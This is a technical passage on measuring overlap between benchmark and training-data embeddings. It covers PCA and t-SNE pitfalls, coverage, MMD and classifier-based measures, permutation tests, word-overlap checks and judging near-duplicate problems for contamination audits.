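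A balanced pool gives every group the same share, which makes a gap between groups most likely to appear in the plot. An analyst can balance the pool by drawing equal numbers of queries from each group, or by keeping all the data and weighting each query so that the groups count equally in the mean and the covariance matrix. Balancing is usually the best default for comparing a training set with a benchmark, but it also makes trivial differences prominent, such as an instruction about answer format that appears only in the benchmark queries.

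In a pool of many datasets, one unusual dataset can also determine one of the plotted axes. We can add a fourth axis with a variance of 1 to the example, and a set of server logs. The logs lie 20 away from both groups on the fourth axis and midway between them on the third. If the logs make up 10% of the pool and the other two groups 45% each, the fourth axis has a variance of 1 + 0.09 × 400 = 37, and the third has about 6.6. PCA now plots the fourth and first axes, which explain 81% of the variance. The plot shows the logs far to one side and the benchmark on top of the training data.

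This happens with real data too. *A Genome-Wide Scan of Ashkenazi Jewish Crohn's Disease Suggests Novel Susceptibility Loci* first plotted its participants alongside several Jewish groups and reference groups from Africa, East Asia and Europe. The first component separated Africans from everyone else, and the second separated East Asians. After the researchers removed the African and East Asian groups, the first component showed the distinction they needed, between European and Jewish ancestry.

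The fitting sample matters less when the analyst keeps more components. A direction that falls from second to third place disappears from a two-dimensional plot but stays among the first 64 components. In *MorphoHELM*, Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) reduced embeddings of microscope images from several laboratories to 64 components before comparing them. In the settings they tested, results were nearly identical whether they fitted PCA on all the data or only on data from the laboratory that supplied the query. They still advise fitting only on data already seen when the aim is to analyse new data.

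### The one-way rule

A linear projection never increases the distance between two points. To see why, take two embeddings a and b, and split their difference into the part that lies in the plotted plane and the part perpendicular to it. Write P for the projection onto the plane. By Pythagoras,

‖a − b‖² = ‖P(a − b)‖² + ‖(a − b) − P(a − b)‖²

The last term is a square, so it cannot be negative, and therefore ‖P(a − b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖. Subtracting the mean m from both points does not change this, because m cancels in a − b.

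If every benchmark query in a PCA view is at least 3 units from every training query, the two sets are at least 3 units apart in the full space as well. Queries that overlap in the plot can still be far apart in the full space, because the discarded term can have any size. In the three-axis example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) coincide on the first two axes but are 5 units apart. In the colour example, projection shortened the distance between Black and each primary colour from 1 to 0.82, and a different choice of samples shortened one of those distances almost to zero.

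Under this rule, a PCA view can support the geometric part of a claim that a benchmark lies away from the training data, because that claim requires a gap. Many published plots are instead used to show that the training data covers a benchmark, which requires closeness that a PCA view cannot establish.

For embeddings of length 1, the rule also limits the cosine similarity. Since ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), two queries plotted a distance g apart have a cosine similarity of at most 1 − g²/2 before centring. If a benchmark query is plotted at least 0.5 from every training query, its similarity to each of them is at most 0.875.

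The rule requires unscaled projected coordinates. Some software divides the coordinates on each axis by their standard deviation. This gives both axes the same spread and can make a small difference look large. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis to Detect and Correct for Population Stratification* uses the entries of the eigenvectors as coordinates, which has the same effect. In its example, three populations that differ equally from each other appear unevenly spaced because their sample sizes differ.

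A real gap may also be less important than it looks. Suppose we add 400 more axes to the three-axis example, each with variance 1 and no difference between the groups. With equal shares, the plot looks exactly as before, with two clear clusters, but it now explains only 4% of the variance. In the full space, two random queries from the same group are typically about 28.8 apart, and two from different groups about 29.2. So although the clusters are real, a benchmark query is typically hardly any farther from a training query than two training queries are from each other.

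The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some linear projection keeps all pairwise distances among N points within a chosen tolerance, if it has enough dimensions. With the version of the formula in Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, the guarantee requires about 440 dimensions for 10,000 queries and a tolerance of 50%. Fewer may suffice for particular data, but two are far too few for the lemma to guarantee that any linear projection, PCA or another, preserves the distances.

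### Being inside the training data

A benchmark that falls within the cloud of training points seems to require only interpolation, which means filling gaps between known examples. Formally, "within" usually means inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

The one-way rule also holds here. If a query is a weighted average of training points, its projection is the same weighted average of their projections, so a query inside the hull stays inside, but one outside can land on either side. Balestriero and colleagues showed how reducing dimensions loses this information, using the corners of a hypercube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. They reduced the corners to two dimensions with eight common methods, including t-SNE. None of the plots preserved whether points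 were inside or outside the hull, and most of the errors made outside points appear inside.

PCA was not one of the eight, but it is a linear projection, so we can count how many corners of a hypercube it would misplace. An eight-dimensional hypercube has 256 corners, and its projection onto any plane is a polygon with at most 16 corners. At least 240 of the hypercube's corners therefore land within the hull of the others, although none of them lies there in the original eight dimensions.

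The hull test is not useful in the full space, because practically any benchmark would fall outside the hull, as would a random tenth of the training data held out from the rest. Balestriero and colleagues show that, for points spread evenly through a ball with p dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of points exceeds roughly 2^(p/2)/p, which is about 10 trillion for p = 100. They also tested a million ImageNet photographs, using embeddings from a trained image classifier. When they kept 10 of the 512 dimensions, 90% of the held-out test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. These test images came from the same source as the training images, so falling outside the hull doesn't show that data comes from a new distribution.

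Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects to the choice of space. The study compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode data in a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The resulting space had few dimensions, and fewer for better models. Most test items were inside the hull in that space. The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, and the answer depends on which space one considers right. They agree that whether test items are inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, so a coverage analysis loses little by leaving this measure out.

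### Why the rule fails for t-SNE and UMAP

Many papers use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA because the clusters look cleaner. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours. It adjusts the scale for each point, so that a point in a sparse region gets about as many neighbours as one in a dense region. It then arranges the points on the plot so that their neighbours match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP does something similar with a weighted network of nearest neighbours.

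UMAP and t-SNE do not apply one fixed linear map to all the points, so the proof above does not carry over. A plotted distance can be larger than the original, and the ratio between them varies across the plot. Both methods can show a gap inside a group that is continuous in the full space, and the width of a gap has no reliable meaning. According to Mao and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP roughly preserve short distances but distort the overall geometry, while PCA-type methods preserve long distances.

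If benchmark and training queries are thoroughly mixed in a t-SNE plot, many of them are probably neighbours in the full embedding space too, although this isn't guaranteed. A gap between the two groups is only weak evidence of distance, so t-SNE is a poor basis for arguing that a benchmark lies far from the training data.

The sizes and shapes of clusters can also be misleading. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* uses t-SNE plots to compare four ways of choosing 15% of Vision-Flan. The plot of the random selection has a sparse ring around its edge, which the paper takes as a sign of bias in the full dataset. The ring could just as well come from t-SNE, which tends to push points without close neighbours outwards. The scores of models trained on each selection are much better evidence for the paper's method.

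The same paper also measured how well PCA and Isomap preserve nearest neighbours. Isomap measures the distance between points along paths that run from neighbour to neighbour, then looks for a layout that preserves those path lengths.

| Dataset | PCA | Isomap | Components for 90% of variance | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan | 0.383 | 0.499 | 379 | 8.25 |
| OpenHermes | 0.256 | 0.426 | 553 | 10.83 |

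This score is usually the share of each item's nearest neighbours that are still its neighbours after the reduction. If that is the definition here, PCA lost more than 60% of those neighbours on Vision-Flan and nearly 75% on OpenHermes. The paper does not state how many dimensions PCA kept, so the loss in a two-dimensional plot could be greater.

The last two columns suggest why Isomap does better. The intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the data varies in near a typical point. Around any one query there are about ten, but these directions change from place to place and together fill hundreds of dimensions. Similarly, a driver on a long curved road moves along one dimension, but no straight line follows the road. Projecting such data onto a flat plane puts distant parts of it on top of each other. This is a reason to distrust overlap in a PCA view, but not a strong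 reason to switch to Isomap, which lost at least half the neighbours and does not follow the one-way rule.

### Stability checks

Like the check with a second embedding model, these checks need a claim written down in advance, such as "the benchmark forms a separate cluster." Each check repeats the plot with one change to see whether the claim still holds.

Repeating a PCA view on new random subsets tests whether a pattern is an accident of the sample. In *PACE*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that one way of training an embedding model caused embeddings of similar length to point in similar directions. They drew four more subsets with different random seeds and made a PCA view of each. The pattern appeared every time with that training method and never with a model trained on cosine similarity.

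*Pandora* (Haag, Jordan and Stamatakis, 2025) measures how stable PCA results are for genetic data. By default, it makes up to 100 resampled versions of a dataset and runs PCA on each. It then shifts, scales, rotates and reflects the results to line them up, because components can flip or swap places between runs. The average similarity over all pairs of results is a stability score between 0 and 1. Each individual also gets a score, which researchers can use to find people whose position changes between runs.

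Pandora resamples the genetic markers, on the assumption that they vary independently, and keeps the same people throughout. Embedding coordinates are not independent in this way, so for query embeddings it makes more sense to resample the queries used to fit the PCA, then project one fixed set of queries onto each set of axes and compare the results.

Small samples often fail this check. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* describes a threshold below which a component computed from a sample is unrelated to the true one. If the background variance is 1 in all p directions, a direction in a sample of n queries needs a variance above about 1 + √(p/n) for PCA to find it. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 queries, the threshold is 4.2, so the means of two equally large groups must be more than about 3.6 standard deviations apart. With 10,000 queries, the threshold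 is 1.3 and a gap of 1.1 standard deviations is enough. These figures are rough because real embeddings have uneven backgrounds, but they suggest that the main axes of a plot with 100 queries per dataset may be partly noise.

Resampling keeps each dataset's share of the data the same, so any effect of those shares recurs in every resample. A plot can therefore be stable even when the datasets are badly unbalanced. In the three-axis example, where the benchmark makes up 1% of the data, nearly every large resample would show the same false overlap.

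To deal with this, the analyst reweights the data and repeats the plot with equal shares, with shares proportional to dataset size, and perhaps with something in between. The lobster study similarly reran its classification of hybrids after cutting the larger reference group to 38 animals, the size of the smaller one. If a gap appears with equal shares but not with proportional ones, the one-way rule implies that the gap is real and that the proportional plot left out the direction it lies in. Small changes can switch the plot from one picture to the other near the point where two axes have equal variance, which was a share of 14% in the example.

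When the pool contains several datasets, the analyst should also refit the PCA with each one left out in turn. If removing the server logs reveals the gap between benchmark and training data, the logs were determining one of the plotted axes. The omitted dataset can still be plotted by projecting it onto the new axes.

Reading the ten queries at each end of an axis is often enough to tell whether it reflects subject matter, length or a template. *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* reports that the leading components of genetic data have sometimes captured things other than ancestry, such as family relationships between participants and faults in the measuring equipment. Geneticists often thin out strongly correlated markers before they run PCA. A comparable step for queries is to keep one copy of each template in the fitting sample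 and project the rest onto the resulting axes.

The last check is to look at components beyond the first two. In the three-axis example with a 1% benchmark, the gap is visible in a plot of the first and third components but not in the standard plot. With real embeddings, a table is more practical than dozens of plots. It can list, for each of the first 50 components or so, the difference between the benchmark and training means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A large value indicates a difference that the two-dimensional plot may not show. However, 50 small values do not establish overlap when it takes 379 or 553 components to reach 90% of the variance. In that case, it is simpler to use measures computed without any projection.

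## Measuring overlap in the full embedding space

Overlap measures that use all the embedding coordinates keep the directions that PCA drops. But a result such as 0.3 means little unless the analyst also knows the score for two samples of the same data.

To see how far the measures can disagree, suppose each embedding is a single number, with benchmark queries at 0, 1, 2 and 10 and training queries at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.9.

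### Nearest-neighbour similarity

For benchmark queries b₁, …, b_N and training queries t₁, …, t_M, the average nearest-neighbour similarity is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(bᵢ, tⱼ)

If we use distances instead of similarities, we take the minimum instead of the maximum. The benchmark points in the example are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 8.1 from their nearest training points, for an average of 2.25. In the other direction, the training points are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 from their nearest benchmark points, for an average of 0.25. So every training point is close to a benchmark point, but one benchmark point is far from all the training data. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both directions separately when comparing generated images with real ones, because a single symmetric score would hide this difference.

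The point at 10 accounts for most of the 2.25 average, which would be 0.3 without it. Percentiles are therefore more informative than the average, and checking for leakage requires the list of closest matches. The measure also does not account for how much training data is nearby, so a benchmark query with one close neighbour scores the same as a query with ten thousand.

### Coverage scores

The simplest coverage score uses the same distance limit, or radius, for every benchmark query. With a radius of 0.5, the training data in the example covers the points at 0 and 2, or 50% of the benchmark. The radius is hard to choose because a distance that is large among near-identical arithmetic exercises may be tiny among essay questions.

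Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, set a separate radius for each point. They compared generated images with real ones. If we put benchmark queries in place of the real images and training queries in place of the generated ones, their formula is

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[minⱼ ‖bᵢ − tⱼ‖ ≤ rᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the distance from bᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour within the benchmark. For k = 1, the example gives:

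| Benchmark point | Radius | Distance to nearest training point | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 10 | 8 | 8.1 | no |

Training covers three of the four benchmark points, while the benchmark covers one of the four training points. The training points at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 each have a radius of 0.1, and no benchmark point is that close to any of them. The training point at 1.9 has a radius of 1.5, so the benchmark point at 2 covers it.

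| Measure | Benchmark to nearest training point | Training to nearest benchmark point |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, nearest-neighbour radii | 75% | 25% |
| Coverage, fixed radius of 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Average distance | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The adaptive-radius measure shows the training data covering the benchmark better than the benchmark covers the training data. The other two measures give the opposite order. The results differ because the adaptive-radius measure compares each gap with the spacing within the set being covered, and three of the training points are so close together that a gap of 0.2 is large by comparison.

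The isolated point at 10 has a radius of 8 because its nearest neighbour in the benchmark is at 2. If we move the training point at 1.9 to 2.1, it is 7.9 away from 10, which is within the radius, so coverage rises from 75% to 100%. An unusual benchmark item can therefore count as covered by a very different training query. The reverse error can occur when a benchmark contains many items built from a template that differ only in their numbers. Those items get very small radii, and training queries on the same subject may fail to cover them.

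Naeem and colleagues centred the radii on real images because generated sets tend to have more outliers. An older measure, recall, centres them on the generated images. When they added outliers to the generated images, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Training sets are usually messier than benchmarks, so centring the radii on benchmark queries makes sense for the same reason.

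Vashist and colleagues object that the radii are often too large to be informative. They constructed two visibly different pentagons of points for which coverage is a perfect 1.00. They also added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs and compared the results with the originals. Coverage fell only from 1.00 to 0.99, while the average nearest-neighbour distance grew from 31.40 to 35.03. This insensitivity is partly useful for query data, because a lightly reworded benchmark question should count as covered. But a training set can reach 100% coverage whether it is full of copies of benchmark questions or merely shares the benchmark's topics.

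### Distances between whole distributions

Other measures compare the overall mix of queries in the two sets. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is based on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is near 1 for close points and falls towards 0 with distance. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

MMD² = mean k(b, b′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(b, t)

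The first mean is over all pairs within the benchmark, the second over all pairs within the training data, and the third over all pairs between the two. If points are closer to their own set than to the other, the first two terms add up to more than the third.

In the example, a bandwidth of 1 gives 0.42 + 0.73 − 2 × 0.48, or about 0.18. Random divisions of the same eight points into two sets of four average 0.27, so by this measure the benchmark and training data are more alike than a typical random split. This is because the kernel between 10 and every other point is practically zero, so it makes no difference which set contains 10, or whether that point lies at 10 or at 1,000. A much larger bandwidth would make the measure sensitive to the outlier but less sensitive to differences between points near 0, and a very large one compares little more than the two means. A common default is the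 median distance between points.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that points have to move to turn one set into the other. For two equally large sets of numbers, it pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ |b₍ᵢ₎ − t₍ᵢ₎|

In the example, W is (0.2 + 0.7 + 1.6 + 8.1) / 4 = 2.65, most of which comes from the outlier. Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. The sliced Wasserstein distance is instead the average W over projections of both sets onto many random directions.

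Each slice is a linear projection, so the one-way rule for PCA applies here too. A slice cannot exaggerate a gap, but it can shrink it a lot. If two sets are separated by a distance g along a single direction in 384 dimensions, the gap in a random slice averages about 0.04g, so a value of 0.02 may reflect a substantial difference.

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human text. It groups the pooled embeddings into clusters and records the share of each set in each cluster. Suppose the clusters in the example are the points from 0 to 1, the points at 1.9 and 2, and the point at 10. The benchmark's shares are then P = (½, ¼, ¼) and the training data's are Q = (¾, ¼, 0). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), is a standard measure of the difference between two such lists, but here it is infinite because the training data has nothing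 in the third cluster. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each list with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c·KL(P‖R)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under that curve, and it equals 1 when the two lists are identical. It detects missing or over-represented clusters but ignores everything inside them, so its value depends on how many clusters the analyst asks for.

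These distribution measures can help check whether a training set has roughly the same make-up as a benchmark, but none of them is suitable for finding leaks. Replacing 20 of 100,000 training queries with verbatim benchmark items changes only 0.02% of the training set, which would hardly change any of the measures.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

If a classifier can't tell benchmark embeddings from training embeddings, the two sets are hard to distinguish, at least for that type of classifier. The analyst labels each embedding by its source, trains on part of the data, and measures accuracy on the rest:

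accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[predicted source of xᵢ = true source of xᵢ]

*ChEmbed* applied this method to its two collections of chemistry texts. The researchers reduced the embeddings to 64 principal components and trained a logistic regression on them, which separates classes with a flat boundary. They recomputed the PCA on each fold's training texts, so the held-out texts could not influence it. Accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 96.1% when they varied the number of components or the random split.

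Chance accuracy is 50% only when the two sets are the same size. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) tests accuracy against max(n, m)/(n + m) for sets of n and m items, which is the accuracy of always guessing the larger set. With 100 benchmark queries and 900 training queries, this baseline is 90%. The chance level of AUC, by contrast, is 0.5 regardless of the set sizes.

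A classifier can find differences that a plot leaves out. *MT-RGCN-DTI* (2026), a study of interactions between drugs and proteins, plotted its embeddings with PCA but measured separability on all 128 dimensions, because the two plotted components could not show it.

A classifier can distinguish two groups of queries with high accuracy even when the distance between the groups is small. In the previous section's example with 400 extra axes, queries from different groups were hardly farther apart than queries from the same group, yet a classifier that had learned the right direction would still identify the group correctly about 99% of the time. Nearest-neighbour measures would therefore show much more overlap than the classifier, and both results would be correct.

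The next step is to find out what the classifier relies on. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of web-search questions set in Korean contexts, includes 100 synthetic questions alongside its verified ones. A classifier given the question text separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.887, but one given only question length reached 0.789. The researchers attribute much of the separation to the synthetic questions being longer and having a different mix of categories. The label for reasoning format contributed little, so the high AUC is weak evidence that the synthetic questions require a different kind of reasoning.

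### Reference values

The split baseline is a natural upper reference for similarity. The analyst randomly divides the benchmark into halves A and B and measures the average similarity of A's queries to their nearest neighbours in B. The analyst then repeats the measurement, replacing B with a training sample of the same size. Using several random splits shows how much the baseline varies.

The analyst can get a lower reference by applying the same procedure to unrelated text, which measures the similarity the embedding model assigns to queries with nothing in common. Suppose A's average nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.70 to B, 0.55 to the training sample and 0.30 to an equally large sample of cooking questions. The training data is then (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or about 63%, of the way from unrelated text to the benchmark itself. Repeated templates in the benchmark raise the split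 baseline and make the training data look farther away, so the analyst should remove them first or keep each template's items in the same half.

For nearest-neighbour coverage, Naeem and colleagues derived the expected value when both sets come from the same distribution. For k = 1 the argument is short. Take one benchmark query. Its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be any of the other N − 1 benchmark queries or the M training queries, and the query counts as covered if that neighbour is a training query. The expected coverage is therefore

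M / (M + N − 1)

This holds for any distribution in any number of dimensions. For general k, the expected coverage is

1 − [(N − 1)⋯(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)⋯(M + N − k)]

In the one-dimensional example, two samples of the same data would have an expected coverage of 4/7, or 57%. The 75% that looked incomplete is higher, although four points per set are far too few to draw any conclusion. For large samples of equal size, expected coverage is about 50% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 5. With 500 benchmark queries and 100,000 training queries, it is 99.5% for k = 1. A reported coverage of 95% would then leave ten times as many benchmark queries uncovered as expected for samples of the same data.

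Average distances also depend on sample size. Vashist and colleagues measured the average distance from each photograph in a fixed set of 10,000 real photographs to its nearest neighbour in a second set of real photographs. The average fell from 10.57 to 9.90 to 9.56 as the second set grew from 10,000 to 30,000 to 50,000. They consider this desirable because a denser sample covers the images better, but it is a source of error when comparing training sets of different sizes. The distance to the nearest of M points shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With d around 10, as in the instruction datasets of the previous section, a training set 100 times larger has nearest neighbours about 37% closer even if its contents are no more relevant.

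In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) tested whether two red-team benchmarks, which contain prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, resemble real use. Kaur compared the 520 prompts of AdvBench and the 400 of HarmBench with 9,089 first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The comparison used embeddings from a small sentence model and, separately, vectors of weighted word counts. It lacks a reference value, which limits what we can learn from it.

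| | Word counts | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to user queries in two quite different representations. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks occupy a narrow region separate from ordinary traffic. The claim that the region is narrow is well supported, but whether it is separate is harder to judge without knowing how similar user queries are to each other. People ask chatbots about almost everything, so two random user queries may well have a similarity of about 0.05. If so, user queries are no more similar to each other than to benchmark prompts.

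Kaur also computed MMD and sliced Wasserstein distances, the latter with 500 random directions. The distances between the two benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022) were about as large as those between the benchmarks and the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur takes this to mean that the benchmarks do not jointly approximate real use. But this result fits poorly with the study's description of the benchmarks as partially redundant, since redundant benchmarks ought to be closer to each other than to other data. Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from the real attacks they are supposed to imitate.

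### Permutation tests and the size of a difference

A permutation test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the labels "benchmark" and "training" meant nothing. The analyst pools the queries, shuffles the labels, recomputes the measure, and repeats this R times. If c of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (R + 1)

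With eight points, we can check every possible labeling instead of shuffling the labels. The benchmark points in the example average 3.25 and the training points 0.7, a difference of 2.55. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight points as benchmark, and 24 of them give a difference of at least 2.55. The p-value is therefore 24/70, or 0.34, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

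In *ChEmbed*, none of 999 shuffles reached the classifier's real accuracy, which gives p = 0.001. More shuffles might have produced a smaller value.

*CondRelBench* has the same limitation. The paper supplements its exploratory PCA plot of PubMed, Reddit and synthetic paragraphs with several tests. One measures the average cosine distance of each source's paragraphs from their own mean embedding. This distance was 0.287 for the synthetic paragraphs, 0.363 for PubMed and 0.476 for Reddit, and the differences were statistically significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁶²). This is good evidence that some sources are more varied than others, but it does not show that they occupy different regions of the embedding space, because a tight cluster and a loose one can have the same centre.

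The paper's MMD permutation tests do address location. All three pairs of sources differed significantly, each with a corrected p-value of 0.002997. This is 3/1001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles and a correction for three comparisons. So apparently no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one for any pair, and we can't tell from the p-values which pair differs most. The MMD values could have helped, but the paper reports only the p-values.

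Shuffling individual queries assumes that they are independent, but queries built from the same template are not. Kaur gives the standard correction for this clustering, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of queries per template and ρ is the correlation between queries from the same template. For 520 queries with ten per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 274. In a permutation test, the simplest remedy is to keep queries from the same template together when shuffling.

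A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Suppose two datasets differ by 0.05 standard deviations on one axis and not at all on the others. With 10,000 queries in each, a test on that axis gives a p-value of about 0.0004, but the best possible classifier would identify the source of a query only 51% of the time. Such a small difference probably could not explain a benchmark score. With 100 queries in each, the same test would most likely miss the difference. Training sets are large enough that nearly any two sources will differ significantly, so the write-up should report the size of the difference next to its reference values and use the p-value only to rule out chance. Even a large difference may not affect scores, so its effect has to be tested separately.

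### Word overlap as a cross-check

Word-overlap measures need no embedding model and take minutes to run. The Jaccard similarity of two texts with word sets A and B is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Using pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) instead of single words partly accounts for word order. These measures detect verbatim copies regardless of how an embedding model was trained, but they miss most paraphrases. For example, "Reverse a Python list" and "flip the order of an array" have no words in common.

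Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, applied several such measures. Their system writes lessons from chess tutorial videos into a text memory for a language model to consult. To check for leakage, they compared each of 110 test questions with 174 questions generated from the training videos and with 2,564 chunks of the videos' subtitles, keeping the highest similarity each time. In the table, TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, and LSA compresses the TF-IDF vectors to 128 dimensions so that texts with related vocabulary get similar vectors.

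| Measure | Training questions: mean | Training questions: 90th percentile | Subtitles: mean | Subtitles: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram overlap | 0.295 | 0.452 | 0.208 | 0.286 |
| Jaccard | 0.389 | 0.468 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| LSA cosine | 0.419 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.513 |

No test question reached 0.8 on any measure, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this rules out trivial lexical leakage. Their design is better than most because they search all the training questions and subtitles, and report the upper end of the distribution as well as the mean. The result is good evidence that no test question is a verbatim copy of a training question.

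The Jaccard result is much weaker evidence for the comparison with the subtitles. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the size of the smaller word set divided by the size of the larger. If a question has 40 distinct words and a subtitle chunk has 120, the maximum is 0.33 even when the chunk contains the entire question. A threshold of 0.8 would then find nothing, whatever the data contained. The share of the question's words that appear in the chunk, |A ∩ B| / |A|, does not have this problem. Scoring reworded test questions against the originals would also help test the threshold.

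Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, show why the whole distribution matters. They trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts and tested them on other datasets. Most test prompts had a maximum Jaccard similarity below 0.3 to the training prompts, and they describe the overlap as limited. But when they trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, 10.2% of the test prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9. They had removed common words, so some of these could be short prompts that happen to share their few content words. However, the share was still 8.8% when they compared bigrams and kept all words, so most of these prompts are probably near copies of training prompts. About a tenth of the test set may therefore not have been out-of-domain.

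Measuring word overlap as well as embedding similarity is most useful where the two disagree. High word overlap with low embedding similarity often points to a processing fault, such as a truncated input. High embedding similarity with low word overlap may mean that the training item paraphrases the benchmark problem or only shares its topic, and the analyst has to read both items to find out which.

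## Checking whether near neighbours are the same problem

Whoever reads a benchmark item next to its near neighbours, whether a person or a language model, needs a definition of "the same problem".

### Near but different, same but distant

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) quotes two GSM8K problems that differ only in names and numbers. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. The training problem has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the comparison is at 30. An embedding model would probably place the two problems very close to each other, although the answer is 50 for the test problem and 47 for the training problem.

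Equivalent problems are harder to spot when their wording differs. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it with a training item that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The two texts share few words, but if we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second.

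Researchers disagree about whether the Emil and Diane problems count as the same problem, because it depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues leave the question open. The reviewers in Xin's *What Should We Remove?* (2026) counted such pairs as different problems. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA language models, lists "same method, different numbers" as a form of contamination. Two audits that use different definitions could therefore report very different duplicate rates for the same data, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

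No similarity threshold can replace this reading. Xin compared 1.67 million training items from 16 collections of maths problems with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled pairs without seeing the similarity scores. For 80 training items that had at least one candidate match, they labelled every match. Removing every item with a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more to a benchmark item would have removed 59 of the 80, but for 52 of those 59, every match was a different problem.

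The next table shows Xin's results on three collections held out for testing. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the rule flags. The cosine rules also flag pairs with high word overlap.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
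| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Search followed by a language-model judge | 98% | 98% |

The recall figures count only duplicates that the search had already found. Since the search kept pairs with a cosine of 0.80 or higher, 99% recall at that threshold is almost guaranteed. The judge's precision excludes pairs that the reviewers could not decide. If we count those as errors, precision drops to 94% here and to 81% on the other 13 collections. The judge still did far better than any threshold.

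Spiesberger and colleagues found a very different relationship between similarity and duplication in programming problems. Among the candidates they sampled, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 was therefore usually a duplicate in their data, but usually not in Xin's. They used a different embedding model, a different subject and a broader definition of a duplicate, any of which could explain the difference.

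One threshold may not work even within a single benchmark. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

### Retrieving candidates and judging them

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied three collections of factual questions with no exact duplicates between training and test sets. For 1,000 test questions from each collection, human annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any paraphrases. They found paraphrases for 28–34% of the test questions.

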